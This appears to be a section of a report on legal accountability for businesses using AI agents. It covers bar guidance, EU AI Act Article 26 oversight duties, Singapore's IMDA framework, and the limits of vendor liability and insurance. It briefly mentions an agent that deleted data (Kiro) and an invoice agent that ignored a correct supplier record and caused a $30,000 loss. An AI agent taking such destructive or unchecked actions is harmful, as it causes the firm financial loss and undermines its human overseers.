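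State bars have since addressed agents directly. The State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance* tells lawyers not to let agents give legal advice or file court documents without meaningful supervision and review. The bar added this guidance in May 2026, according to Internet For Lawyers. Its accompanying *Agenda Item 6.3* says that more autonomy calls for stronger oversight. Alabama's 2026 opinion applies lawyers' existing duties to their use of agents and creates no new ones, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

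The Oregon State Bar has issued an opinion on agents that talk to potential clients. It bases the lawyer's duty on supervising the company that provides the agent, and doesn't treat the agent itself as an assistant, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). This is sensible, because a provider can answer questions and change its product. But the lawyer still needs to look at what the agent tells people, because even a good provider's agent can make mistakes.

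An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, argues that a duty to review everything conflicts with using tools that work on their own. The conflict is real for an agent that holds hundreds of conversations a day. It is less so for court documents, because a lawyer who doesn't have time to check one can decline to file it. Holding that lawyer fully responsible is fairer than doing the same to a manager who has to clear 400 packets by evening.

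### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires firms that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Firms must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A firm that assigns oversight to someone without the authority to intervene has failed in its own duty. The article sets no minimum time for review, but a supervisor assigned 20 hours of checking a day could reasonably argue that the firm didn't provide the necessary support.

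High-risk uses include employment decisions, credit and insurance. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that matches invoices to orders probably wouldn't.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Cooley (2026). For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is August 2, 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems on the EU market before December 2, 2027, will come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, unless replacing its model counts as a substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not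 they are modified.

Singapore launched IMDA's framework, which is guidance written specifically for AI agents, on January 22, 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and added company case studies in May (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The framework states that organizations remain accountable for their agents' actions. It suggests that leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams test and monitor them, security teams set basic protections, and users follow the rules and report problems.

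IMDA recommends requiring human approval for payments and other irreversible actions, and checking whether those approvals work. For high-risk actions, a firm can require the approver to write down a reason. This would have made the manager in the example stop and think, and left better evidence of what they had checked. But managers who approve hundreds of payments a day would soon paste in the same reason each time.

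### Recovering the loss from a vendor

The firm in the example has now lost $30,000 and wants to recover it from the agent's vendor. It would first have to show that the vendor broke the contract or violated a legal duty. A wrong answer from the agent may not be enough, because the contract may make the customer responsible for checking the results. The vendor could also blame the firm's settings, much as Amazon attributed the deletion by Kiro to user error.

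Even a successful claim may not cover the loss. Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at what the customer paid over the previous year. If the firm pays $12,000 a year for the agent under such a contract, it could recover at most $12,000 and would lose the other $18,000. The cap doesn't depend on how much money the agent handles, so the firm's risk grows as it gives the agent larger invoices.

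Several companies may also be involved, with one developing the model, another the invoice software and a third the tool that searches for suppliers. The firm may have a contract only with the seller of the invoice software, which could blame the other two. IMDA advises firms to specify in their contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider using the agent if gaps remain. It also suggests asking vendors for logs of tool calls. Without these logs, the firm might be unable to prove that the agent retrieved the right supplier record and then ignored it.

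The drug company MSD by default confines agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's own system, since the vendor may not have tested what its agents do in someone else's. This should also make an error easier to attribute, because fewer vendors' products are involved.

Insurance could cover some of what the vendor doesn't pay, depending on the policy's wording. A policy against cybercrime might not pay if no criminal was involved, and a policy for employees' errors might not cover an agent's. An insurer can also exclude losses involving AI. Because the manager approved the payment, the insurer could call it either a human mistake or an AI mistake. The firm should ask the insurer for a written answer about this exact case before letting the agent prepare $30,000 payments.
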